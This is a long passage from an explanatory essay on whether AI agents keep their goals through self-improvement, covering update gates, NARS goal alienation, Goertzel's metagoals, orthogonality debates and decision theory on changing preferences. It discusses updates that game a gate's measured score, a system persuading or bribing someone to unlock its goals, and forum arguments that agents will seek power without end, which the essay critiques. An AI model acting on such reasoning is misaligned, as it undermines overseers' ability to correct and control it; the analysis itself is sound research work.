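An outside check on each successor faces a different limit. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to a gate that must approve or reject each proposed update to an agent.

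Suppose the present program scores 0 on some task, and someone proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the replacement's own code. The replacement then scores 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either approves a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Letting the gate choose randomly does not help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time in each case. Asking it only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals that contains at least one does not help either, because whoever writes the list can use the same trick.

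These theorems concern a gate that never makes either kind of mistake, whatever program it receives. If its axioms are true, a gate that approves only updates it can prove are good will never approve a bad one, but it will reject some good ones. The Gödel machine has this limitation by design. Designers can also write the successor so that the relevant proof is easy. For example, if the program is a table of fifty responses, they can check it one row at a time. They can also put a small filter between a large program and the valve it controls, and prove that no command opens the valve more than 80%, whatever the program does.

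The filter guarantees a limit on behaviour, but it does not show that the program behind it still has the original goal. To show that, the designers would have to state the goal formally and prove that the program pursues it, which is much harder for a large trained network than for a table. They could also install a permanent proof checker and require every version to submit its changes to it. Because the checker would examine each proof as it arrived, no version would have to establish in advance that all later proofs could be trusted. But the system could never improve the checker or its axioms, and the designers would have to stop it from building a successor elsewhere.

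A system can also settle for trust over a limited period. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the Löbian obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, which limits self-improvement but doesn't prevent it, and that a system can still aim for approximate trust over a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can provide both guarantees if it runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers only a fixed number of them. The guarantees then apply to the score within that time.

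A series of approved updates can still make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct one in which every update raises the score that the gate measures and lowers the true score. Suppose a gate tests greenhouse robots for 30 days. Each new version might grow more plants in those 30 days by using up more of the soil, leaving less for later months. The gate would measure the first 30 days correctly each time and approve every version.

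## Whether a system can form its own goals

In their 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about whether designers could make an intelligent system safe by giving it the right goals. Schemes for proving that a successor is safe assume that the goal worth protecting is the one the designers supplied. Wang thought this goal would not control what the system did later, because an intelligent system produces most of its goals itself.

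### Why initial goals may not settle later ones

No single action achieves a goal such as serving people, so a system has to break the goal into smaller ones, which it picks using its beliefs about what leads to what. Wang points out in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, that such beliefs only summarise the system's experience. They may be wrong, so a derived goal need not follow logically from the goal it came from. For example, a system may want A, believe that B is a step towards A, and then find that achieving B has made A impossible.

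The system could look for such mistakes by checking each derived goal against its source every time it acted, but Wang thinks a system with limited time and memory can't do this. Keeping a derived goal after the original has gone is also often useful, since it may serve other goals or the original may return. The system therefore ends up pursuing some derived goals for their own sake, even when they no longer serve the original. Wang calls this goal alienation. It begins with what the psychologist Gordon Allport described in 1937 as the functional autonomy of motives. For example, people play games for fun, whatever purpose playing once served.

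Designers therefore cannot fix a system's later behaviour by fixing its initial goals. Two systems with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals if their experiences differ. Wang opposes requiring a system to prove that a derived goal is consistent with the original ones before adopting it, because he thinks such a system would do only what its users literally asked, as ordinary computers do. People can still influence a system's goals by influencing its experience, since each alienated goal came from an earlier goal and a belief. Wang therefore does not conclude that intelligent systems will be out of control, and he expects a safe system to result mainly from education.

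### How NARS derives goals

Wang's theory underlies a program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2022) describes how the program handles goals. A goal in NARS is a statement that the program tries to make true, such as "the door is open". NARS starts with no goals. Users enter some, and the program derives the rest.

Each goal has a desire-value, which consists of two numbers. The frequency, f, is close to 1 if the evidence favours making the statement true and close to 0 if the evidence is against it. The confidence, c, is higher the more evidence there is. NARS combines them into a measure of desirability:

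d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

With almost no evidence, d is about 0.5. NARS actively pursues a goal only if d is above a set threshold, and a higher threshold makes the program more cautious.

When NARS has a goal A and believes that B leads to A, it derives the goal B. It adds the new evidence to B's desire-value but does not act on B at once, because doing so might ruin something more important. If it keeps deriving B, from the same goal or from others, its confidence in B rises until B passes the threshold for action.

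Goals also compete for processing time. Each has a priority, which fades but can rise again. In each cycle, NARS is more likely to select a goal with a high priority. If the selected goal is already true, NARS moves on. If it can act on the goal directly, such as by braking, it does so. Otherwise, it looks for further goals that might help. When its store of goals is full, it deletes those with the lowest priority.

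Suppose a hospital robot runs on NARS with a threshold of 0.7, and a nurse gives it the goal of delivering medicine. It believes it can deliver only if its battery is charged, and that standing on the charging dock charges it. It therefore derives the goal of being on the dock. The table gives invented desire-values for that goal at three times.

| Situation | Frequency | Confidence | Desirability of being on the dock |
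|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has derived the goal once | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| It has derived the goal many times | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Being on the dock has made it miss several deliveries | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

At first the robot does not act on the dock goal. After its battery has run low many times, it goes to the dock whenever it can. Then the ward closes for a month, and the delivery goal loses priority until NARS deletes it. The dock goal survives because the robot's goals of keeping its camera and radio running continue to produce evidence for it.

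When the ward reopens, the nurse enters a new delivery goal with a desirability of 0.8. The robot must leave the dock to deliver anything. It adopted the dock goal in order to deliver medicine, but that goal has the higher desire-value, and NARS settles conflicts in favour of the higher value. The robot therefore stays at the dock, fully charged, and delivers nothing.

The robot may correct itself. Each missed delivery is evidence against being on the dock, and the robot leaves once the desirability of being there falls to 0.59. But if the delivery goal fades from memory before producing enough evidence, the robot has no reason to leave.

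Hahm, Xu and Wang give two demonstrations. In one, NARS has the goal of touching a finish line, meets an obstacle and derives the goal of jumping over it. In the other, it controls a car with the goals of driving forward and not hitting pedestrians, and it brakes when a pedestrian appears in the road. The demonstrations show that NARS can derive useful goals and settle a conflict between goals, but derived goals don't replace the original ones in either case. The researchers expect this could happen over a very long lifetime.

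### Muehlhauser's reply and the disputed premises

Muehlhauser replied that such goals are only instrumental and that an advanced system would protect its final goal. It would therefore stay on the dock only while this helped it deliver medicine. His own example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. He was fairly confident it would do so.

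The two men were using different distinctions. A goal is original or derived depending on where it came from, and final or instrumental depending on why the system pursues it now. For example, somebody who took up running to lose weight may come to value running for its own sake. Running is then a derived goal that has become final. Muehlhauser's reply works only for systems that prevent derived goals from becoming final.

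They also defined intelligence differently. Muehlhauser defined it as the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and thought this covered adaptive systems like Wang's. Wang answered that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems like AIXI, a theoretical agent that does not work under limited knowledge and resources, and so did not apply to NARS. Wang writes in his book that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence, but this claim depends largely on his definition. A program that kept its goal fixed and still outdid people at science and war might not be intelligent in his sense, but it would be no less dangerous. The stronger part of his argument is that every real system is short of knowledge and time, which is true however intelligence is defined.

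It is also unclear whether a system like NARS has a final goal to protect. In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang objects that AI researchers usually represent a goal as certain, static and complete. NARS has many goals, and no single one is above the rest. It scores each event by how far the event would bring about an overall desired state, but that state is a way to compare goals and has no content of its own. NARS could in principle derive something like goal preservation. If it believed that keeping the delivery goal in memory led to more deliveries, it could derive a goal of keeping the delivery goal there. But this new goal would compete with all the others and might lose.

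Whether derived goals must become independent of their sources depends partly on how much computation it takes to keep them connected. Wang thinks it would be very inefficient, if not impossible, for a system always to remember where each goal came from and take this into account. Keeping a record takes little computation, and NARS keeps a limited one, but repeatedly checking whether each goal still serves its source takes much more. Designers could require this check only for goals that take up a lot of time or could do serious damage. Hahm, Xu and Wang note that users can also keep an original goal active by entering it again from time to time. This does not weaken the derived goals that compete with it, however.

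Wang's hope for education depends on how far people can control a system's experience. He says that full control is practically impossible and that even good education cannot guarantee safety. One reader of the dialogue objected that people are terrible at educating children. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people, which prompted the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Unlike parents, developers can restore an earlier copy of a program after a lesson goes wrong, or give a thousand copies different lessons and keep the best. But they lose much of this control once the system is working in the world, where most of its later goals would form.

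### Goals about how goals change

Some designers accept that a system will form new goals and try to influence which ones it forms. In *La VIDA*, Addison considers an agent whose goals become invalid in a situation its designers did not foresee. She gives it a motivation system that prompts and constrains its choice of new goals, so that they use its skills and respect social norms. In her experiments, the agent pursued more useful goals with the motivation system than without it. But the motivation system adjusts to experience, so it could drift as well.

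In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving a system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals should change. He doubts that locking part of a very capable system would be enough, because the rest of the system may find ways around the locked part, or the system may persuade or bribe somebody to unlock it. He therefore wants the system itself to care about managing its goals sensibly. One kind of metagoal aims to keep the goals stable, and another allows them to change but limits how fast they change.

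Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal for stability asks the system to modify itself so that, after each interval of length N,

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)),

where c is a fixed number below 1. In other words, each change must be smaller than the last by at least a certain factor. If c is 0.8 and the first change has size 1, later changes are smaller than 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. All the changes together add up to less than 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. The goals therefore settle down, but they may do so at a point almost five times as far from the original goals as the first change took them.

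### What the contraction mapping theorem adds

Goertzel supports this design with the contraction mapping theorem. A function F is a contraction if it brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y), with c < 1.

The theorem guarantees that such a function has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point that F leaves unchanged, and that applying F repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence that approaches it. The space must be complete, which means roughly that it has no gaps where a limit should be. For example, if F halves a number and adds 3, starting from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and starting from 20 gives 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on. Both sequences approach the fixed point, 6.

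In Goertzel's model, each point is a probability distribution over the possible states of the whole system, including its goals, and F describes how this distribution changes over a long interval. At a fixed point, the system may keep learning and acting in new ways, but its overall pattern of change stays the same. Its goals can keep moving too, because the world keeps disturbing them. Suppose that in each round the system moves its goal a fifth of the way back to a resting point, and a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 then moves the goal again. The standard deviation of the goal's distance from the resting point settles at about 1.7 instead of shrinking to zero.

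The metagoal is not enough to make F a contraction. The metagoal compares successive goals of one system, whereas a contraction must bring any two starting points closer together. If one copy of a system always has the goal of growing wheat and another always has the goal of growing roses, both are perfectly stable, but their goals never get any closer. Goertzel, who describes his proofs as rough sketches, argues informally that stabilising the goals would also bring different starting states together, but this does not follow.

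If F were a contraction, it would have only one fixed point, and the system would approach it from every starting state. Since the initial goals are part of the starting state, the wheat grower and the rose grower would end up with the same distribution of goals. The theorem would guarantee stability, but the initial goals would not matter in the long run. To preserve a particular goal, designers would have to build it into the rule that changes the system, or show that F is a contraction only within a small region around that goal and never takes the system out of that region.

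Goertzel lists several ways his assumptions could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or the environment might disturb its goals faster than it can stabilize them. A rare event might cause one very large change. The measure of distance between goals might also miss important differences, which is a serious danger because a small edit can reverse a goal. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes only one word, so a measure that counted words would show little change.

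The metagoal may also lose its influence as the system changes. Goertzel's more flexible versions let the system revise the metagoal, and even the measure of distance, provided that these revisions also shrink. But a system that can revise its measure of distance might make a large change of goal register as small. For his analysis, Goertzel imagines a second measure that never changes, but he does not prove that changes that shrink by the system's own measure also shrink by the fixed one.

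The metagoal for gradual change requires that the goals move by at most k in each interval of length N, or d(G(t + N), G(t)) ≤ k. This limits the speed of change but not the total. If k is 0.01 and the interval is a week, the goals can move by up to 0.52 in a year and 5.2 in ten years. The slow pace gives people time to notice and object. Goertzel bases one version on Schauder's theorem, which says that a continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. The theorem gives no simple method of reaching that point, so the system has to search for it, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself. Goertzel infers that the system would have to remain simple enough to understand itself.

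He also suggests a mixture, in which the system lets its goals change gradually when it can manage the change reliably and otherwise keeps them stable. If it fails badly at its goals for a long time, it becomes more likely to change them. This could be a poor rule for a system with a difficult but important goal, such as preventing a disease, since failure would give it a reason to switch to an easier one.

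Goertzel claims only to offer a way to make good outcomes more likely, not to guarantee them. The dispute between Muehlhauser and Wang still applies to his proposal. In a system like NARS, a metagoal would be one more goal competing for attention. If the system reliably protected the metagoal, it would have something much like the protected final goal that Muehlhauser described.

### By what standard would a system choose?

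Deriving new goals from old ones is different from choosing a final goal. A system that sets aside every goal it has and tries to choose a new one needs some standard for the choice. If it picks whatever goal would most reduce suffering, then reducing suffering was already its final goal, and it has only chosen a means. If it chooses the standard first, it needs another standard for that choice, and so on without end. If it picks at random, it gets a goal but has no reason for having it.

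This regress objection shows that a system cannot have a reason to adopt a new final goal unless it already cares about something that supplies the reason. Final goals can still change in other ways, such as through damage or retraining. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the objection leaves out how much a system's goals depend on what it understands. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a system with a general understanding of the world may well revise its final goal as that understanding grows. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own goal, an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant.

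One of his arguments is that a new picture of the world can change what a goal means, as in de Blanc's corridor. He borrows an example from Steve Petersen, who asked whether something still counts as a paper clip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. A superintelligence that decided it doesn't count would have no reason to turn the whole planet into paper clips. More precise wording would not remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. An agent told to collect phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning materials released, would have to decide what to do after learning that it doesn't exist.

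This shows that an agent's behaviour can change while the wording of its goal stays the same. But finding out what a goal requires is not the same as choosing a goal. *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some goals refer to properties that an agent has to discover. An agent told to keep patients healthy cannot decide for itself what health is, and when it learns that a treatment does harm, it will stop using the treatment without changing its goal. Totschnig's argument is stronger when the old goal does not determine the answer, as with phlogiston. The agent then has to settle something its designers left open, and they may not be able to predict how.

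Totschnig's other argument is that a generally intelligent system would understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it. The system would therefore check whether a goal that people gave it was valid, and adopt a goal that fitted the values it recognised. Totschnig considers four views of where values come from (the objective world, reason itself, evolution, or the agent's own will) and expects the system to change its original goal whichever view is right.

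This argument doesn't establish that what a system knows would change what it does. A chess program might know all of moral philosophy and correctly report that nothing justifies its goal of winning. It would stop trying to win only if something in it made its choices depend on whether its goals were justified. Designers could build a system that way, and a system trained on human writing might turn out that way. But such a system would already have the aim of pursuing only justified goals, and the regress objection applies to that aim.

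### Imperfect agents and fixed goals

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) responds to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but mainly because they will not reason perfectly. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so an agent's model will be imperfect, and the agent may not foresee that an action will change its goal. An agent with little time may also knowingly accept this risk by settling for the first option that is good enough. For example, it might install an update that it scores at 95 out of 100, when another hour of thought would have found one that scores 97 and has no chance of changing its goal.

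These are good reasons to expect some goals to change, but an agent whose goal changes through a mistake or an accepted risk has not chosen its new goal. Dennis also questions whether an agent has to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines an agent that makes paper clips because it wants to serve humanity and switches to making something else once people have enough. Its final goal is fixed, but it takes up and drops other goals so freely that many people would call it autonomous.

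She also points out that not every AI system has a quantity to maximise. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that either holds or does not. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paper clips can finish. If the goal does not require it to keep the clips safe afterwards, adopting a new goal then does not conflict with the old one. An agent whose goals can be completed therefore has much less reason to preserve them, though something else still has to supply the next goal.

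### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) raises a related objection to the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the claim about escape concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve goals. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and its conclusion does not follow. They accept that an AI system with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

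The usual reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A system that could outplan people in every field might escape their control even if it never questioned its goal. The ability to reflect on goals also doesn't guarantee that a system will change them. It could compare its goal with others, describe the objections to it and predict what philosophers would say, and use all this to pursue the same goal more effectively. Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that general intelligence includes a disposition to give up bad goals. If they define general intelligence that way, it is an open question whether the systems people build will have it.

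To illustrate the disagreement, the philosopher Derek Parfit's example is useful. He describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild pain on any other day. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a fully rational person would come to care about all days equally. If that is right, some goals are irrational in themselves. But the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for example by planning months ahead to have all his painful dental appointments on Tuesdays.

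A reply in *Orthogonality thesis seems wrong*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether some goals are objectively better than others. Even if there are moral truths, a system might learn them and not act on them. Refuting the thesis would require showing that a system could not become good at prediction and planning without also coming to care about the right things.

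### The argument from a possible objective goal

Another LessWrong post, *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof*, argues that every intelligent agent will end up with the same goal, which is to seek power without end. It reasons that an intelligent agent will realise it does not know everything, so there might be something it cares about without knowing it. *Alignment is not intelligent*, by the same writer, says more simply that an agent with no preferences will not conclude that all outcomes are equally good, because it might have a preference later. The agent will decide to prepare for as many possible preferences as it can, and power is useful for most of them.

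The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has no goal that it knows of.
2. There may be a goal that it ought to pursue, or that it will come to have.
3. The agent cares now about achieving that goal, whatever it turns out to be.
4. Gaining power would help it to do so.

The argument depends on premise 3. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an objective goal exists, and that having power would raise its chance of achieving such a goal by 50 percentage points. If it values achieving the goal at 1,000, seeking power is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5, before subtracting any downsides. If it does not care about objective goals, the value is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0, and would still be 0 if the agent were certain that an objective goal existed. Not knowing whether such a goal exists can explain why the agent assigns it a 1% probability, but not why the agent would value achieving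 it.

A forum member writing as Gerardus Mercator objects that he sees no reason why an intelligent agent would look for objective goals unless its utility function already had a term for them. An agent with such a term already has a final goal, which is to do whatever it objectively ought to do, and the regress objection applies to it as to any other agent.

The version about later preferences has the same gap. An agent may predict that it will want something next year and not care whether it gets it, because wanting one's later preferences satisfied is itself a preference. People usually have that preference, so it seems obvious to them that an agent would too.

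Premise 4 is also doubtful, even for an agent that does care. The unknown goal might be to leave other beings alone, or to interfere with the world as little as possible, and an agent that had spent years gathering power would already have failed at it. Suppose that gaining power would add 1 to the value of the outcome under 60% of the goals the agent considers possible and subtract 2 under the other 40%. Seeking power then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, so the agent does better not to seek it. Gallow likewise found no general tendency to gather resources in an agent whose desires he drew at random. An agent that wanted to do what it ought to do would need some idea of what that might be before it could tell whether power would help.

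## Acting now when one's later goals may differ

An agent may know that its goal will change and be unable to prevent it. The LessWrong post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an agent whose final goal is to make cups, but which knows that this goal will change to making paperclips on New Year's Eve. The only thing it can do until then is start a paperclip factory. The post's question is when the agent will start it.

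### Cups now, paperclips later

The post's writer thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory at once. On this view, intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent already knows what it will desire from January. The writer concludes that intelligence can conflict with a final goal, which would make the orthogonality thesis false.

This definition of intelligence does not specify whether the agent's present or later desires count. One commenter points out that before New Year, the agent does not want paperclips. It does not object to them either, so it might or might not start the factory. The writer replies that having some paperclips will be better than having none once the goal has changed, which is true by the later goal, but the agent does not have that goal yet.

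Austin Long, another forum member, points out that a small difference is enough to break the tie. If starting the factory would reduce the number of cups even slightly, the agent waits. It also takes any available action that would produce slightly more cups or make the change of goal less likely. If it cannot predict its new goal, it has no reason to build the factory even for its later self's sake, since the new goal could be to have as few paperclips as possible.

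Another commenter thinks the agent has had one goal all along, to make cups until 2025 and paperclips after that, just as an order for cups that are green until New Year and blue afterwards is a single order. An agent with this goal would start the factory early enough to be ready in January. A third proposal treats the case as two agents, a cup-lover that ceases to exist at the end of the year and a paperclip-lover that replaces it. The cup-lover would sacrifice the means of making paperclips to make more cups while it can.

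These answers describe different agents, and we could tell the agents apart by offering each a way to cancel the change. The agent that simply wants cups would accept, while the agent with the dated goal would refuse, because continuing to make cups in January would violate its goal. The original puzzle has no single answer because it doesn't specify which agent it describes, and none of the answers conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

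The writer's own rule is that an agent should judge an outcome by the goal it will have when the outcome arrives. This rule has a worse problem, because Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent follows it and gives itself a goal that it cannot fail to achieve. Gerardus Mercator considers a paperclip-maker that expects to become a paperclip-destroyer after a year. He thinks it would make long-term decisions by its present goal, and might destroy itself shortly before the year was up or build a successor that still had the goal of making paperclips.

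### Planning around a later self

Economists and philosophers studied similar problems in people long before anyone raised them about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but together serve them badly.

The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered somebody who plans his spending over a period and is free to revise the plan. On date τ, he values a plan at

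Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is what he consumes at date t, u is the utility he gets from it at the time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. As time passes, τ moves forward and every future date gets closer. Strotz proved that the person will keep to his original plan in general only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that he discounts at a constant rate.

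Suppose instead that he gives weight 1 to today, 0.6 to tomorrow and 0.5 to the day after. On Monday he owns something he can exchange for 10 units of utility on Tuesday or 13 on Wednesday. That day, these are worth 6 and 6.5 to him, so he plans to wait until Wednesday. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.8, so he takes the 10. Suppose he could also have exchanged it on Monday for 6.2 units, or given up 0.2 units that day to lock it away until Wednesday. Strotz distinguishes three ways he might proceed.

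| Approach | What he does | Value by Monday's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planning | Plans to wait until Wednesday, then takes the 10 on Tuesday | 6 |
| Consistent planning | Foresees that he will not wait, and sells on Monday | 6.2 |
| Precommitment | Pays for the lock and gets the 13 on Wednesday | 6.3 |

A consistent planner chooses the best plan among those he will actually carry out. Precommitment does better here because the lock costs less than 0.3. If it cost more, he would do better to sell. Strotz precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest on the money. He thought people would precommit much more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they also pay to keep their options open.

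In Strotz's model, the person's goal changes only as the dates get nearer. The cup-maker's goal changes more drastically, but it can take the same three approaches. If it plans naively, it starts building a cup plant that will be ready in March and abandons it in January. If it plans consistently, it concentrates on cups it can finish by December. If it can precommit, it gives the plant to somebody who will keep it running.

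Peter Hammond extended the analysis to changing tastes in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). His best-known example is a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he tries the drug intending to stop and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, Hammond's term for someone who predicts his own later choices, he never tries it.

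If the drug were not addictive, the sophisticated man would try it. The possibility of addiction therefore changes his choice, even though he does not become addicted in either case. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes would produce this pattern, since he ranks trying the drug and stopping first in both cases. An observer who did not know that he expected his tastes to change might wrongly conclude that they had already changed.

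A sophisticated agent that cannot precommit never gets its favourite outcome. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses resolute choice, which would let the agent reach that outcome. The agent picks the plan it now likes best and then follows it even if its preferences change. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that an agent that does not revise its plan over time can also be less vulnerable to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

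Pettigrew objects that resolute choice seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Once an agent could plan its whole life, it would have to follow that plan from then on. For a program, this would mean keeping the goal it had when it first became able to plan, however little it knew at the time.

### The Russian who binds his later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as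 no longer existing.

In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could reasonably refuse even if he is thinking clearly, because she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that only the young man could release her from it. This differs from a case where he begs for cigarettes he had asked her to withhold, since his judgment might then be impaired.

Parfit's reasoning relies on his view of personal identity. He argues that what matters in a person's survival is how strongly memory, character and intention connect the different parts of a life. We can therefore divide a life into successive selves where these connections are weak, much as historians divide a nation's history into periods.

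Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this view undermines the promise it is meant to protect. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young Russian cannot give away land that a later self will inherit. Twenty years will have changed his wife too, so perhaps she is no longer the self who promised. If the loss of his ideals counts as his death, she is his widow. Beck also notes that the husband keeps many of his memories and traits when he loses his ideals, so he may keep some of his right to release her from the promise.

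Beck's objection is about whether the Russian would be treating his later self fairly. It is easier to answer the separate question of whether binding that self serves his present goal. If he wants the peasants to have the land and the document makes this more likely, he should sign. A program in his position could bind its later self by giving another system the only password that unlocks its goal.

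But the Russian might also change his mind for a good reason. Suppose he learns that the land carries debts that would ruin anybody who received it. His younger self would have wanted to know this, and would not have wanted the document to stand. He could have allowed for this by writing the document so that he could revoke it if the gift would hurt the peasants, but not simply because he wanted to keep the land. In the 1973 version of the example, he asks his wife to regard the older man as his "later self". The version Beck quotes from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* has "corrupted later self" instead, which assumes that he could only change for the worse.

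### What it is worth to keep options open

The writer of the cups puzzle also tells a story in which people must choose among five alternatives, and the wise men they consult cannot agree on how to decide. A simple man then suggests that, since nobody knows which is best and they may find out later, they should choose the one that leaves most freedom to change the decision. The economist David Kreps gave a mathematical account of this kind of preference in 1979. His agent first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. With probabilities for the later tastes, the value of a menu A is

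V(A) = Σₛ p(s) · max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x in A.

Here s is a taste the agent may have later, p(s) is its probability, and U(x, s) is the utility of option x to an agent with that taste. Someone choosing a restaurant today for a meal on Friday might value each menu this way, because she does not know whether she will want fish or meat. Under this formula, adding an option never lowers a menu's value, since the later self can ignore the new option.

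Suppose an agent that wants cups must choose between two plants. The cup plant makes 10 cups and nothing else. The adaptable plant makes 7 of whatever the agent wants when production starts. With probability p, the agent's goal changes to paperclips before then. Assume that if the goal changes, the cup plant still runs and the agent switches the adaptable plant to paperclips.

| How the agent judges the result | Cup plant | Adaptable plant | Better choice |
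|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 10 | 7(1 − p) | Cup plant, whatever p is |
| By whatever goal it then has | 10(1 − p) | 7 | Adaptable plant if p is above 0.3 |

The adaptable plant is worse by the present goal even if that goal stays the same, and it makes no cups if the goal changes. If the later agent would shut down the cup plant too, the comparison is between 10(1 − p) for the cup plant and 7(1 − p) for the adaptable plant. The cup plant is still better unless the change is certain, in which case neither plant makes any cups.

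Kreps's formula corresponds to the bottom row, because it scores each option by the taste the agent will have when it chooses. The simple man's advice therefore follows only if the agent gives weight to its later goals. An agent that cares only about cups may still want some flexibility, such as a plant that can burn either gas or oil, because it may lead to more cups. It has no reason to give anything up for the ability to make paperclips.

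Such an agent may even want fewer options. If it judges the menu by its present goal but expects its later self to choose by a different one, an extra option can do harm, as addiction does in Hammond's example. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model so that an agent can sometimes prefer commitment. An agent in this model can want a restaurant to offer a choice of meals on Friday but serve no alcohol.

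We may not be able to tell why an agent built the adaptable plant. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models like Kreps's cannot separate an agent's later tastes from its beliefs about how likely they are. In the formula, a taste with probability 0.2 and a utility of 5 adds as much to the menu's value as one with probability 0.5 and a utility of 2. The agent might think it will probably want paperclips, or it might think it probably won't but would value them highly if it did.

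*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines the choice of a menu with the agent's later choice from it, and shows what both must look like if the agent correctly anticipates its tastes. Observing the later choice also makes it possible to identify the probabilities and utilities that Kreps's model leaves mixed together. The paper also describes an agent that completely overlooks some of its later tastes. An agent might build the cup plant because it gives its later goals no weight, or because it never considered that it might want paperclips.

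### Telling learning from damage

Whether an agent should give weight to its later goals depends partly on why they will differ. Suppose its final goal is to make whatever a town needs, which it now thinks is cups. With probability p, it will discover that the town needs paperclips. Cups would then be worthless by its present goal, so the cup plant has an expected value of 10(1 − p) and the adaptable plant 7. If p is above 0.3, the agent should choose the adaptable plant even if it gives no weight to later goals, because its final goal stays the same and only its beliefs change. The same is true more generally of an agent that has a fixed goal but does not know what it is.

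When an agent expects to learn something, its present judgment should match the average of the judgments it may reach. Suppose a survey will leave the agent either 90% or 30% confident that the town needs cups, with equal probability. It should be 60% confident now. If it were only 50% confident, it would have no reason to wait for the survey before moving to 60%.

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applies a similar rule to desires. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and he proposes a principle called Desire Reflection. As the blog post *Regrets?* (2009) puts it, you should desire something now as much as you expect to desire it later.

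Arntzenius uses the principle against evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 to an evidential agent and taking both is worth $11,000. But the agent knows that once it learns what is in the closed box, it will wish it had taken both, because taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

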